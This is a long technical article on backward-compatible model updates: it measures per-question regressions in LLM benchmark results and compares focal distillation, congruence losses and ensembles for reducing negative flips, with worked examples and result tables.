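5. Divide each question's change in *p* by 0.085. The result is its RCI. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration, because normally distributed errors go beyond those limits only 5% of the time.

The score on a Llama question therefore has to change by at least 1.96 × 0.085 = 0.167, and the score on a Qwen question by at least 0.107. Because scores move in steps of 0.1, both thresholds require a change of two answers out of ten.

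| Share of all 2,000 questions | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points thus hid reliable deterioration on more than a tenth of the questions. The losses also clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, where it improved on only 66 questions for every 100 on which it deteriorated, but it improved in the other three subjects. Qwen 3 got worse at law.

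For the Llama update, Cacioli also compared the RCI with single greedy answers. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) showed no change under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding marked 329 questions as changed, and 83 of these (25%) had no reliable change. Cacioli's paper mistakenly describes the 25% as a share of the unchanged questions. Greedy decoding marked only about 5% of the questions without a reliable change as changed.

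### How far to trust these results

The threshold of two answers in ten is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. If a model gets a question right half the time and nothing changes, two sets of ten answers will still differ by two or more correct answers about 50% of the time. The RCI doesn't account for this because it applies one average error to every question, and that average is lowered by questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which have almost no random variation. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification and reports that separate estimates by difficulty found even more reliable changes, but that doesn't justify the threshold for questions of medium difficulty.

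Many of the changes were too large for this to explain. At least half of Llama's reliable changes involved five or more answers out of ten, and at least half of Qwen's involved about nine. The main finding, that questions moved in both directions, probably still holds. The exact percentages are less certain, as are the error rates for greedy decoding, which assume that the RCI is right.

Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the version labels to see how many changes would appear by chance. For Qwen, the 95th percentile of the shuffled results was 299 questions. The 306 improvements exceeded it, but the 254 deteriorations did not. That doesn't show the deteriorations were noise, because the two could not both have exceeded 299 when only 560 Qwen questions changed reliably. The test is better suited to checking whether one direction outnumbers the other than to checking whether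 the changes are real.

Another problem with the Llama results is that Cacioli gives 426 reliably changed questions for the whole benchmark but 591 for a subset of it, which is impossible. The 10.3% in the table comes from the smaller total, which includes about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations. Both counts are below the permutation threshold of 229, while the counts from the larger total, 321 and 270, are above it.

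The choice of questions also affects the rates. Both Llama models always failed or always succeeded on 52% of the questions, and both Qwen models did so on 67%. A test with ten samples is unlikely to detect a change on these questions. Cacioli excluded them from part of the analysis, and 86% of Qwen's remaining questions changed reliably. A benchmark with fewer very easy or very hard questions would show more change from the same update.

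Some of the movement was regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Llama 3 answered 187 of the remaining questions correctly at least eight times out of ten. Of these, 105 deteriorated and none improved. A score near the top has little room to rise, and some high scores were lucky. Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain why Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, since it should affect all subjects similarly.

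All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, and Cacioli ran them quantised, with the weights stored at reduced precision. Larger models might behave differently.

### Fifty answers per question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times per question. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a Fisher exact test, which compares two sets of right and wrong answers, found a significant difference after correction for testing many questions.

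| Update and benchmark | Accuracy change (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
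| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu's permutation test suits this problem better than Cacioli's. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two models and divided them at random into two sets of 50, which simulates an update that changes nothing. In at least 95% of 1,000 repetitions, no question counted as reliably changed. Some individual findings may still be wrong, because the correction for multiple tests allows up to about one in twenty to be false.

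Xu and Wu then drew one answer at random from each set of 50 to imitate an ordinary test. Across all their comparisons, including a direct update from 5.4 to Sol, the full data contained 202 reliable deteriorations. The single answers showed a negative flip in only 87 of these. They also showed 88 other negative flips: 54 on questions where the full data were inconclusive, 26 where the models were practically equivalent and 8 where the new model was reliably better. About half of the negative flips in the single answers were therefore reliable deteriorations.

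The size of the loss also depended on the scoring rule. The 3.9-point loss in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. This update would cause problems for software that needs an exact format, but a person reading the answers might not notice.

The rates don't carry over directly to other uses. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied, and rejected well-known ones such as GPQA Diamond because too few of their questions qualified. The study also covers only one company's models.

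### A measuring procedure

Both models should answer the same questions under the same conditions, with the prompt, date, software and scoring rule fixed in advance. Pairing the answers also gives a more precise estimate of the gain. Following Miller, the tester gives each input a difference of +1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the accuracy gain is then

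√((churn − gain²) / number of inputs)

In the example, the standard error of the gain is √((0.13 − 0.05²) / 10,000), or 0.36 points. It would be 0.54 points if the tester treated the two accuracies as unrelated. The 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points on the gain of 5 points and 0.4 points on the NFR of 4%. With only 500 inputs, the margin on the NFR would be 1.7 points. It would be wider if the inputs came in related groups, such as several questions about one text. In Miller's tests, allowing for such groups made the standard error of a score up to three times larger.

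For models that sample their answers, the tester should repeat each question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repetition. Pairing the answers by question lowers this to 8 points, and also repeating each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

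Asking each question two or four times can make an average score much more precise, but it can't identify which questions got worse. Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question. With three, even a fall from all right to all wrong is not significant at the 5% level in a Fisher test. With ten, a question that was always right has to fall to five or fewer right answers, and with 50 it has to fall to 44 or fewer. Correcting for testing many questions makes these limits stricter. To save money, a tester could ask every question a few times and then collect many new answers to the ones that seem to have got worse. Judging those questions on the new answers alone avoids mistaking regression toward the mean for a real decline.

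Teams should run the same procedure twice on the old model, treating the second run as the update. Any flips between the runs are noise. If the old model in the example had an NFR of 2.5% against itself, the update would account for only about 1.5 points of the 4%. A team that trains its own models can also retrain the old one with a new random seed to see how many flips come from retraining alone. Xie and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model they fine-tuned for seven tasks. The average NFR was 4.31% after retraining the same model and 4.57% after moving to a larger version, so retraining alone could explain most of the flips seen with the larger model.

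Finally, the tester should report the four counts for the whole test and for each subject, task type and user group that matters. This is how Cacioli found Llama's losses in physics. But each category needs enough questions to support a conclusion. In Xu and Wu's data, accuracy in military science fell by 27.5 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but that category contained only four questions.

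## Training with the old model as a teacher

When a test finds too many negative flips, the team can train the new model to imitate the old model's answers on the training data. The old model itself is usually already in use and can't be changed. Yan and colleagues proposed this method in 2020, along with a variant called focal distillation. Ricci and colleagues used focal distillation as part of their own method in 2025.

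### The congruence loss

Ordinary training depends only on the new model's outputs and the true labels. Yan and colleagues add a second term that refers to the old model:

*L* + λ · *C*

*L* is the usual training loss, and *C* is the congruence loss, which falls as the new model comes closer to what the old model did well. λ sets how much the congruence loss counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. For each training example, the congruence loss is the distance between the new model's output and a target, multiplied by a weight that can depend on whether the old model got the example right.

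The simplest version is Bansal and colleagues' penalty for new errors. Its target is the true label, and its weight is 1 on examples the old model got right and 0 on those it got wrong. The penalty contains no information about the scores behind the old model's correct predictions.

Ordinary distillation trains the new model to match the old model's output and gives every example a weight of 1. That output holds more information than a label. If the old model's scores for a photograph of a husky rank "wolf" a close second, the new model learns roughly how near the picture is to the boundary between the two classes. But the old model also mistakes some huskies for wolves, and the new model learns to imitate those mistakes too.

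Focal distillation keeps the old model's output as the target but changes the weight to

α + β · [old model right]

where the bracket again equals 1 or 0. With α = 1 and β = 5, the settings Yan and colleagues used, an example that the old model got right has a weight of 1 + 5 = 6, and one that it got wrong has a weight of 1.

Suppose that the new model has an ordinary loss of 0.5 on each of two pictures, and that its output is at a distance of 0.4 from the old model's on both. With λ = 1, the total losses are:

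| Training method | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra weight on old successes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 0.5 + 6 × 0.4 = 2.9 | 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9 |

Focal distillation therefore still pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes, but with a sixth of the force.

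Yan and colleagues tried two distances between the old and new models' outputs. The first is half the sum of the squared differences between their logits. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, computed after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature to even out the probabilities. The KL version reduced flips only at temperatures of around 100, where it becomes nearly equivalent to comparing logits. Their printed formula for focal distillation begins with a minus sign, which would reward disagreement with the old model. This is evidently a misprint, and Ricci and colleagues give the formula without it.

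### Results on ImageNet

Yan and colleagues first tested these methods on an update from one ResNet-18 to another, where the old model had an error rate of 30.24%. The distillation rows below use the distance between logits, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Training method | α | β | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
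| Extra weight on old successes | – | – | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Distillation on old successes only | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% | 3.97% |
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% | 2.40% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% | 2.19% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% | 3.63% |

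Ordinary distillation prevented about 40% of the negative flips, and focal distillation with β = 5 prevented 64% while raising the error rate by only 0.18 points. On iNaturalist, the same settings lowered the NFR from 7.77% to 2.71% and raised the error rate from 41.06% to 41.78%. Focal distillation prevented flips at almost the same rate whether the prediction's estimated uncertainty was high or low.

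At β = 20 the method failed, with more errors and with more negative flips than ordinary training. This suggests that such a heavily weighted term disrupted the optimisation, because a model that had only put imitation ahead of accuracy would have ended up close to a copy of the old one, with very few flips. Yan and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

The table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from giving more weight to examples the old model got right, because raising β also makes the distillation stronger overall. The comparison lacks a run with a weight of 6 on every example, which might have prevented nearly as many flips.

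Positive flips also fell by two thirds, which was unavoidable because the two error rates were almost equal. Retraining one network therefore shows how closely the new model can follow the old one, but not whether it can improve while doing so.

### Why the old model's errors are useful to the new one

Although only the old model's correct answers need protecting, imitating all of its answers worked better in the ImageNet test. The NFR was 3.90%, compared with 5.25% when the new model imitated only the correct answers, and the error rate was also lower. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to avoid negative flips.

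The old network's mistakes are useful in training the new one because the test consists of pictures that neither network saw in training. To get the same pictures right, the new network has to reproduce the way the old one tells classes apart. If the old network mistook a husky for a wolf, its scores for that picture help show where its boundary between the two classes lies, and that boundary also determines which huskies it classifies correctly.

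Xie and colleagues found the same order when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Ordinary retraining gave an NFR of 4.17%, distilling only on examples the old model got right gave 3.92%, and distilling on all examples gave 2.94%. The test had only about 400 sentence pairs, so the two distillation results differ by about four pairs. A third rule, which applies the distance to an example only while the old model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the new one does, gave 1.72%.

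*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) gives a different argument for using all the old model's answers. It studies the "anchor" loss from *Launch and Iterate*, the 2016 paper on churn. This loss uses the old model's probabilities as part of the target when the old model's prediction matches the label, and uses the label alone otherwise.

Suppose that 60% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and 40% to class B, and that the old model gives exactly these probabilities. Distillation on every example teaches the new model the same probabilities. With the anchor loss at its strongest setting, an example labelled A has the target (0.6, 0.4), and an example labelled B has the target (0, 1). The average target for A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for B. The new model then learns to answer B, although A is correct more often.

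This bias arises because the old model's "errors" here are due to chance, and the anchor loss treats them as real. The bias doesn't explain Yan and colleagues' poor result with α = 0. Their loss keeps the true label as a target on every example and only adds the distance as an extra term, so in the same situation it would leave the new model at 60% and 40%.

Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on 2,000. For each method, they tried several settings and chose the one with the least churn among those at least as accurate as ordinary training. With a small image network on CIFAR-10, churn fell from 52.0% with ordinary training to 45.8% with the anchor loss and 29.1% with distillation, without a loss of accuracy. On two other datasets, they gradually replaced the old model's scores with true labels on the examples it had got wrong, and churn rose steadily.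 These churn figures aren't comparable with an NFR.

### The price of imitation when the new model is better

Updating to a stronger network is a harder test because the new model can improve more by differing from the old one. Yan and colleagues tried three such updates from ResNet-18. For focal distillation, they again set α = 1 and β = 5 and measured the distance between logits.

| Update | Training method | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
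|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| | Extra weight | 24.41% | 3.78% | 9.61% |
| | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| To DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 22.86% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| | Extra weight | 21.60% | 3.28% | 11.92% |
| | Focal distillation | 23.83% | 2.56% | 8.97% |
| To ResNet-50, with more training pictures | Ordinary | 23.81% | 3.56% | 15.09% |
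| | Extra weight | 23.30% | 3.12% | 15.51% |
| | Focal distillation | 27.90% | 2.44% | 10.23% |

In the move to ResNet-50, focal distillation prevented new errors (negative flips) on 1.97% of the images, but it also prevented corrections of old errors (positive flips) on 2.65%. The error rate was therefore 0.68 points higher than it would have been without focal distillation.

Focal distillation lost more corrections per new error prevented when the new model offered a larger improvement. In the update to DenseNet-161, it lost about five corrections for every three new errors it prevented. When the new model was also trained on more images, focal distillation lost more than four corrections for every new error it prevented. In that case, the new model's error rate was 11.5 points below the old model's with ordinary training but only 7.8 points below with focal distillation, so about a third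 of the gain was lost.

An owner can use these ratios to decide whether focal distillation is better than ordinary training. In the ResNet-50 update, it is better if a new error does at least 1.35 times as much harm as an old error left in place, which may well be true of software that people already depend on. In the third update, a new error would have to do more than four times as much harm.

Giving extra weight to examples the old model got right did surprisingly well here. It prevented fewer flips than focal distillation, but it lowered the error rate in all three updates. Yan and colleagues treat it as a weak baseline, mainly because of the tests in which they retrained the same network, and it did increase both errors and flips on iNaturalist. But it did well again in Ricci and colleagues' 2025 experiments. When they added classes to a ResNet-18 model on ImageNet, it lowered the NFR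 from 9.15% to 7.24%, compared with 7.55% for focal distillation using the distance between logits and 8.09% using the KL divergence.

If the network stays the same and only the data grow, the new model can also start from the old one's weights. With twice as many pictures per class, focal distillation from scratch gave an NFR of 2.85%, compared with 3.98% for ordinary training. Starting from the old weights lowered the NFR to 2.39% and raised the error rate by only another 0.14 points.

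### Setting a cap on negative flips

Xie and colleagues arrived at distillation from another direction. They began by writing down what the owner of a model would ideally ask for:

minimise *L*, subject to NFR ≤ *c*

Here *c* is the highest NFR the owner will accept, ideally zero. An optimiser can't use this condition as it stands. It works by finding out how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights, and the NFR doesn't respond to them: it stays the same until a prediction switches, and then it jumps. Negative flips are also rare, so most examples would give the optimiser nothing to work with. Xie and colleagues therefore relax the problem in three steps:

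1. Replace the NFR with a smooth substitute, *D*. This can be the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities or the distance between the vectors they compute for a sentence.
2. Move the condition into the loss, which becomes *L* + μ · (*D* − *c*). This technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, charges a price μ for each unit by which *D* exceeds the cap.
3. Drop μ · *c*, which is a constant and has no effect on training. What remains is *L* + μ · *D*, or distillation from the old model.

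The relaxed version no longer guarantees the cap. *D* counts every departure from the old model, including corrections of its mistakes. A small *D* doesn't rule out flips, because a slight change in probability can reverse a close decision. To enforce the cap, a team would have to keep adjusting μ until the NFR was low enough. In practice, it chooses μ and measures the resulting NFR. Even a cap that held on the training examples might not hold on new ones.

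The original condition is still useful when a system can adjust something simpler than a whole network. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that answers questions about images and should abstain when a question has no answer. All the answers come from one unchanged model, and the method sets only the threshold for abstaining. It calibrates this threshold on held-out images according to how many correct answers the system would lose.

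### Results on language tasks

Xie and colleagues tested distillation on their seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The old model was BERT-base, with 110 million weights, and the new one was either another BERT-base or BERT-large, with 340 million. The table gives the NFR with ordinary training and with distillation.

| Task | Test examples | New BERT-base | BERT-large |
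|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 1,000 | 4.41% → 1.92% | 2.68% → 2.49% |
| Is the film review positive? | 900 | 1.95% → 0.80% | 1.72% → 1.26% |
| Are the sentences paraphrases? | 400 | 4.17% → 1.72% | 5.88% → 2.45% |
| Are the questions equivalent? | 40,000 | 2.32% → 1.69% | 2.82% → 2.46% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 9,800 | 3.56% → 4.32% | 3.95% → 3.76% |
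| Does the passage answer the question? | 5,500 | 2.35% → 2.47% | 2.64% → 2.54% |
| Does one text imply another? | 300 | 11.43% → 8.30% | 12.27% → 5.42% |

On average, distillation lowered the NFR by about 30% for the new BERT-base and 36% for BERT-large. Unlike in the image tests, accuracy also improved, from 84.1% to 85.8% for BERT-base and from 86.1% to 87.3% for BERT-large. Combining the votes of several new models, which needs no teacher, prevented more negative flips than distillation when the update kept the same network, but fewer when it switched to a larger one.

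Distillation was less dependable than the averages suggest. In the update to BERT-large, almost nine tenths of the average reduction came from the paraphrase task and the last task in the table, which had the least training and test data. On the other five tasks, the average NFR fell only from 2.8% to 2.5%. On the last task, distillation also raised BERT-large's accuracy by seven points, so many of the flips probably disappeared because the model improved overall. The distilled models also had the advantage of more training, with six to eight passes through the data compared with four to six for the others.

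### Which language skills got worse

To find out which skills the negative flips affected, Xie and colleagues used CheckList, a tool that generates test sentences from templates. They tested the paraphrase models on ten skills, with 500 sentence pairs for each. BERT-base failed almost every pair in three of the tests, so almost none of those pairs could become negative flips. It passed almost every pair in the other seven. The table shows the share of pairs in those seven tests that became negative flips in the update to BERT-large, averaged over five training runs.

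| Change between the two sentences | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive, with two people ("Alyssa is remembered by Christian") | 95.5% | 23.8% |
| A word replaced by a synonym | 77.0% | 20.3% |
| Two people trade places (who proposes to whom) | 70.7% | 22.3% |
| A question reworded | 63.2% | 42.0% |
| A modifier added that keeps the meaning | 59.5% | 34.1% |
| Active to passive, with a person and a thing | 58.0% | 52.7% |
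| "He" and "she" reversed | 12.3% | 41.2% |

On the ordinary paraphrase test, the negative flip rate of the same kind of update was under 6%. A benchmark can evidently miss the loss of a whole skill if few of its examples test that skill.

On average, distillation reduced negative flips in six of the seven tests and increased them in the pronoun test. But these averages are very uncertain, because a model tends to pass or fail nearly all the pairs in a test. With one random seed, the ordinary BERT-large had negative flips on 12.5% of the reworded questions and the distilled one on 99.9%. The seven tests also share the same five training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be.

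Xie and colleagues suggest that users could supply their own high-stakes examples for the distillation term, but their paper does not test this. Sentences generated from templates would be a natural choice for a skill that the ordinary training data rarely cover.

### Whether a weaker teacher holds the new model back

The old model is normally the worse of the two, so a new model that imitates it may inherit its faults. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that directly imitating a weaker language model confines a stronger one to the weaker one's level and damages abilities it already has. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this objection for linear regression. A student model trained on a teacher's labels inherits the teacher's error. The student can filter out some of the random errors, but not those caused by what the teacher can't represent,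 and these limit how well the student can perform.

With the congruence loss, the new model also learns from the true labels. Jiang and colleagues work out the effect for an ideal classifier that may depart from the old model only by a limited amount. The best such classifier gives each class the probability

*w* · *p* + (1 − *w*) · *g*

where *p* is the true probability of the class, *g* is the old model's estimate and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Distillation produces the same mixture when the labels have a share *w* of the target and the old model's probabilities have the rest.

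Suppose there are two classes and the right answer has a true probability of 0.9, but the old model gives it only 0.3. With *w* = 0.5, the new model gives the right answer 0.6 and corrects the error. With *w* = 0.2, it gives the right answer 0.42 and repeats the error. The new model corrects the error only if *w* is above one third. If the old model had given the right answer 0.45, any *w* above about 0.11 would be enough. Strong distillation thus preserves the old model's confident mistakes but still lets the new model correct hesitant ones. Real networks only approximate this, but it fits the loss of positive flips in the ImageNet updates.

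The harm might also build up over many updates. Caciolai, Weber and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility for Amazon's Alexa in *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding*. They trained a series of models to sort spoken requests by domain, such as music, with each model distilling from the one before it, and added examples of a new domain in stages. Models trained the ordinary way learned the new domain slightly better than those trained with focal distillation, but the gap didn't widen from one version to the next, and starting from the previous model's weights helped make up for it. When they repeated the experiment with a much smaller language model, whose answers were less accurate, focal distillation did more harm than good.

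Other tests covered single updates in which the training data doubled. On a public dataset, focal distillation lowered the NFR for predicting domains from 2.17% to 1.57%, but accuracy also fell from 91.4% to 90.7%. For predicting the user's intent within a domain, the NFR fell from 2.47% to 1.63% and accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. The NFR varied by about half a percentage point between runs, so the gains are uncertain. On the company's data for these two tasks, focal distillation prevented between 3% and 55% of negative flips, with almost no change in accuracy.

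Caciolai and colleagues used the same α and β as the image tests, but the values have a different effect because the formulas differ. Yan and colleagues take half the sum of the squared differences between logits, while Caciolai and colleagues average them over the classes. With the public dataset's 18 domains, averaging makes the pull towards the old model one-ninth as strong. A team that copies published settings should therefore check which formula they were used with.

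The old model can also pass on errors when labels are wrong. If it predicts a wrong label, focal distillation treats the prediction as correct and gives that example the higher weight. Caciolai and colleagues tested this by corrupting 40% of the labels in the public dataset. Focal distillation then lowered the NFR for domains from 5.9% to 1.3%, but raised the NFR for intents from 4.2% to 5.2%. They conclude that the method is robust to labelling errors, but the result for intents contradicts this.

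The old model is least useful as a teacher for classes it never learned. Ricci and colleagues tested this by replacing a ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet's classes with a ResNet-50 trained on all of them. Focal distillation with the distance between logits lowered the NFR from 6.14% to 5.15% but raised the error rate across all classes from 26.4% to 29.4%. The KL version had almost the same NFR, 5.21%, with an error rate of 26.0%. Ricci and colleagues' own method adds a second teacher, a new model trained in the ordinary way on all the classes.

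Recent work on language models suggests that a weaker teacher can sometimes help. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using 24 teachers. One teacher had only 0.7 billion weights and had trained on 30 billion tokens, yet it improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% relative to training without a teacher. This teacher worked best when imitation made up only 20% of the total loss. Teachers with 0.7 and 1.7 billion weights that had trained on 10 billion tokens were too weak, and made the student worse on every kind of test.

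These results only partly address the objection. The 0.7-billion-weight teacher that improved benchmark accuracy made the student slightly worse at predicting text. Lu and Liu chose the best share for imitation separately for each kind of test, which favours distillation, and they did not measure negative flips. A weak teacher seems harmless or useful when the student follows it loosely, but loose imitation does less to preserve the old model's correct answers.

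The gap between teacher and student is smaller when a team only fine-tunes a model it already has. The teacher can then be an earlier version of the same model, which is one form of what *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls self-distillation. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) studies why this lets a language model learn new tasks while forgetting less than under ordinary fine-tuning. *ELODI* (2022) considers imitating a single model naive and uses ensembles instead.

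### Choosing how strongly to imitate

No setting of α, β and λ suits every update, so a team has to train several candidates and compare both their error rates and their negative flips. Under Jiang and colleagues' cautious selection rule, the team discards any candidate less accurate than an ordinarily trained model, then picks the one whose predictions differ least from the old model's. When the rule is applied to negative flips in Yan and colleagues' ResNet-50 update, it rules out focal distillation and selects the model trained with extra weight on examples the old model got right. Focal distillation would still be the better choice for an owner who considers one new error worse than about three and a half uncorrected old ones.

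## Ensembles, margins and weight averaging

Focal distillation ties the new model to one particular old model, including some of its mistakes. A team can also reduce negative flips by removing the random variation in training that makes any two models differ. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* names ensembles as the main alternative to distillation. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging their logits. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so later methods try to get the same effect from a single model.

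### Why averaged models agree more

If a team trains the same network many times with different random seeds, each run gives slightly different logits for the same picture. Averaging *m* runs leaves the expected logits unchanged but divides their variance by *m*. *ELODI*, by Zhao, Shen and colleagues, works out what this does to an update. When both versions are ensembles of *m* networks, the difference between their logits for a picture has

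- a mean of μ(new) − μ(old), where μ is the average over all possible training runs
- a variance of (σ²(new) + σ²(old)) / *m*, where σ² is the variance between single runs.

If both versions use the same network design and data, their means are equal, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the ensembles grow. If the designs differ, part of the difference remains however large the ensembles are.

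Suppose a task has two classes. A picture's margin is the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one, so a model is right when the margin is positive. Assume the margin is normally distributed across training runs with a standard deviation of 2. For an ensemble of 16 networks, the standard deviation is 0.5. The table gives the chance of a negative flip on three pictures.

| Average margin | Single network replaces single network | Ensemble replaces single network | Ensemble replaces ensemble |
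|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (usually right) | 13% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.2 (close call) | 25% | 19% | 23% |
| −2 (usually wrong) | 13% | 16% | under 0.01% |

Ensembles make errors consistent as well as correct answers. A single network is right 16% of the time on the picture with an average margin of −2, while an ensemble almost never is. Replacing a single network with an ensemble therefore makes a flip on that picture slightly more likely, because the ensemble rarely repeats the old model's lucky correct answers. The old model has to be an ensemble too for the full benefit. Averaging hardly helps on the picture that is a close call.

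### Sixteen networks in place of one

Yan and colleagues repeated the updates they had tested with single networks, this time using ensembles for both the old and the new model. The arrows point from single networks to ensembles.

| Update | Weights in the new model (millions) | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again, ImageNet | 12 → 187 | 30.29% → 25.98% | 6.44% → 1.70% |
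| Same network trained again, iNaturalist | 14 → 221 | 41.06% → 35.42% | 7.77% → 2.01% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 25 → 409 | 25.85% → 22.20% | 4.89% → 1.64% |
| Twice as many training pictures per class | 25 → 100 | 23.65% → 22.09% | 3.98% → 2.75% |
| Larger network and more training pictures | 25 → 100 | 23.81% → 21.98% | 3.56% → 2.71% |
| 1,000 classes in place of 500 | 25 → 100 | 23.65% → 21.98% | 8.05% → 6.72% |

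In the first row, the ensemble of 16 networks prevented about three quarters of the negative flips, more than focal distillation did, and also lowered the error rate. The last three rows use smaller ensembles, which partly explains their weaker results. When the larger network was also trained on more images, focal distillation gave a slightly lower NFR (2.44%), but its error rate was almost six points higher.

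*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) attributes most of the benefit of ensembles to their higher accuracy and only some of it to steadier predictions. Yan and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 support the opposite conclusion. If the relative NFR had stayed at 30.5%, the ensembles' better accuracy would have lowered the NFR only from 6.44% to 5.85%. But the relative NFR fell to 8.9%, so most of the improvement came from the two versions making their mistakes on the same images.

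The effect of ensemble size supports this reading. As Yan and colleagues added networks, the error rate soon levelled off, but the NFR kept falling. Once an ensemble is large enough that its predictions on most images are stable, extra members correct few errors but still make predictions on the remaining borderline images more consistent. They suggest that the NFR might eventually reach zero, even between different designs. In *ELODI*, it approached zero only when both ensembles used the same design. Between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 it levelled off above zero, as the formula for the mean predicts.

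Every member processes every input, so running 16 networks takes 16 times as much compute as running one. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) found that ensembles had higher accuracy and lower churn than its own method, but warns that the extra compute may rule them out in many applications. Yan and colleagues also consider ensembles impractical for large systems and treat the ensembles' results as a target for methods that need less compute.

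### Voting and picking a typical model

A team can replace a deployed single model with an ensemble. Xie and colleagues combined five new language models by voting and compared the result with one old BERT-base. Across their seven tasks, voting lowered the average NFR from 4.31% to 1.90% when the new models were also BERT-base, but only from 4.57% to 3.63% when the new models were BERT-large.

They also tried to find one model that behaves like an ensemble. They trained 20 models to recognise paraphrases and calculated the average NFR each would have if it replaced each of the other 19. They kept the model with the lowest average, which they called the "centric" model. Its NFR against a set of old BERT-base models was 2.79%, compared with 4.30% for an ordinary new model and 3.08% for a five-model ensemble. This method requires 20 training runs but no extra computation when the system is in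 use. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one chosen model and about 200 test pairs.

A model that is typical on a benchmark may not be typical in every skill. On the seven skill tests that BERT-base had passed, an ordinary BERT-large had negative flips on an average of 62% of the sentence pairs, compared with 49% for the ensembles, 34% for the distilled models and 68% for the centric model. Xie and colleagues suggest that an ensemble mainly becomes more compatible with models like its own members, since nothing directs it towards the skills of a different old model.

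### Training one model to behave like an ensemble

Zhao and colleagues designed ELODI, short for Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition, to keep the benefits of an ensemble without the cost of running it:

1. Train eight copies of the new network, each with a different random seed.
2. Average their logits for each training picture.
3. Train another network of the same design on the true labels and these averages together.
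4. Deploy that network and discard the other eight.

The loss is 0.2 · *L* + 0.8 · *D*, where *L* is the usual training loss. *D* adds up the squared differences between the network's logits and the ensemble's, but only over the ten classes with the highest logits. It is limited to these because, with ResNet-18, a class that a new model wrongly chose usually already ranked near the top in the old model's scores, so the remaining classes contribute little to flips.

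ELODI also treats the old model this way, using an ensemble of models with the old design. The table shows the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Positive flips are calculated by subtraction.

| Training method | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single networks | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% | 9.88% |
| Ensembles of eight | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% | 5.85% |
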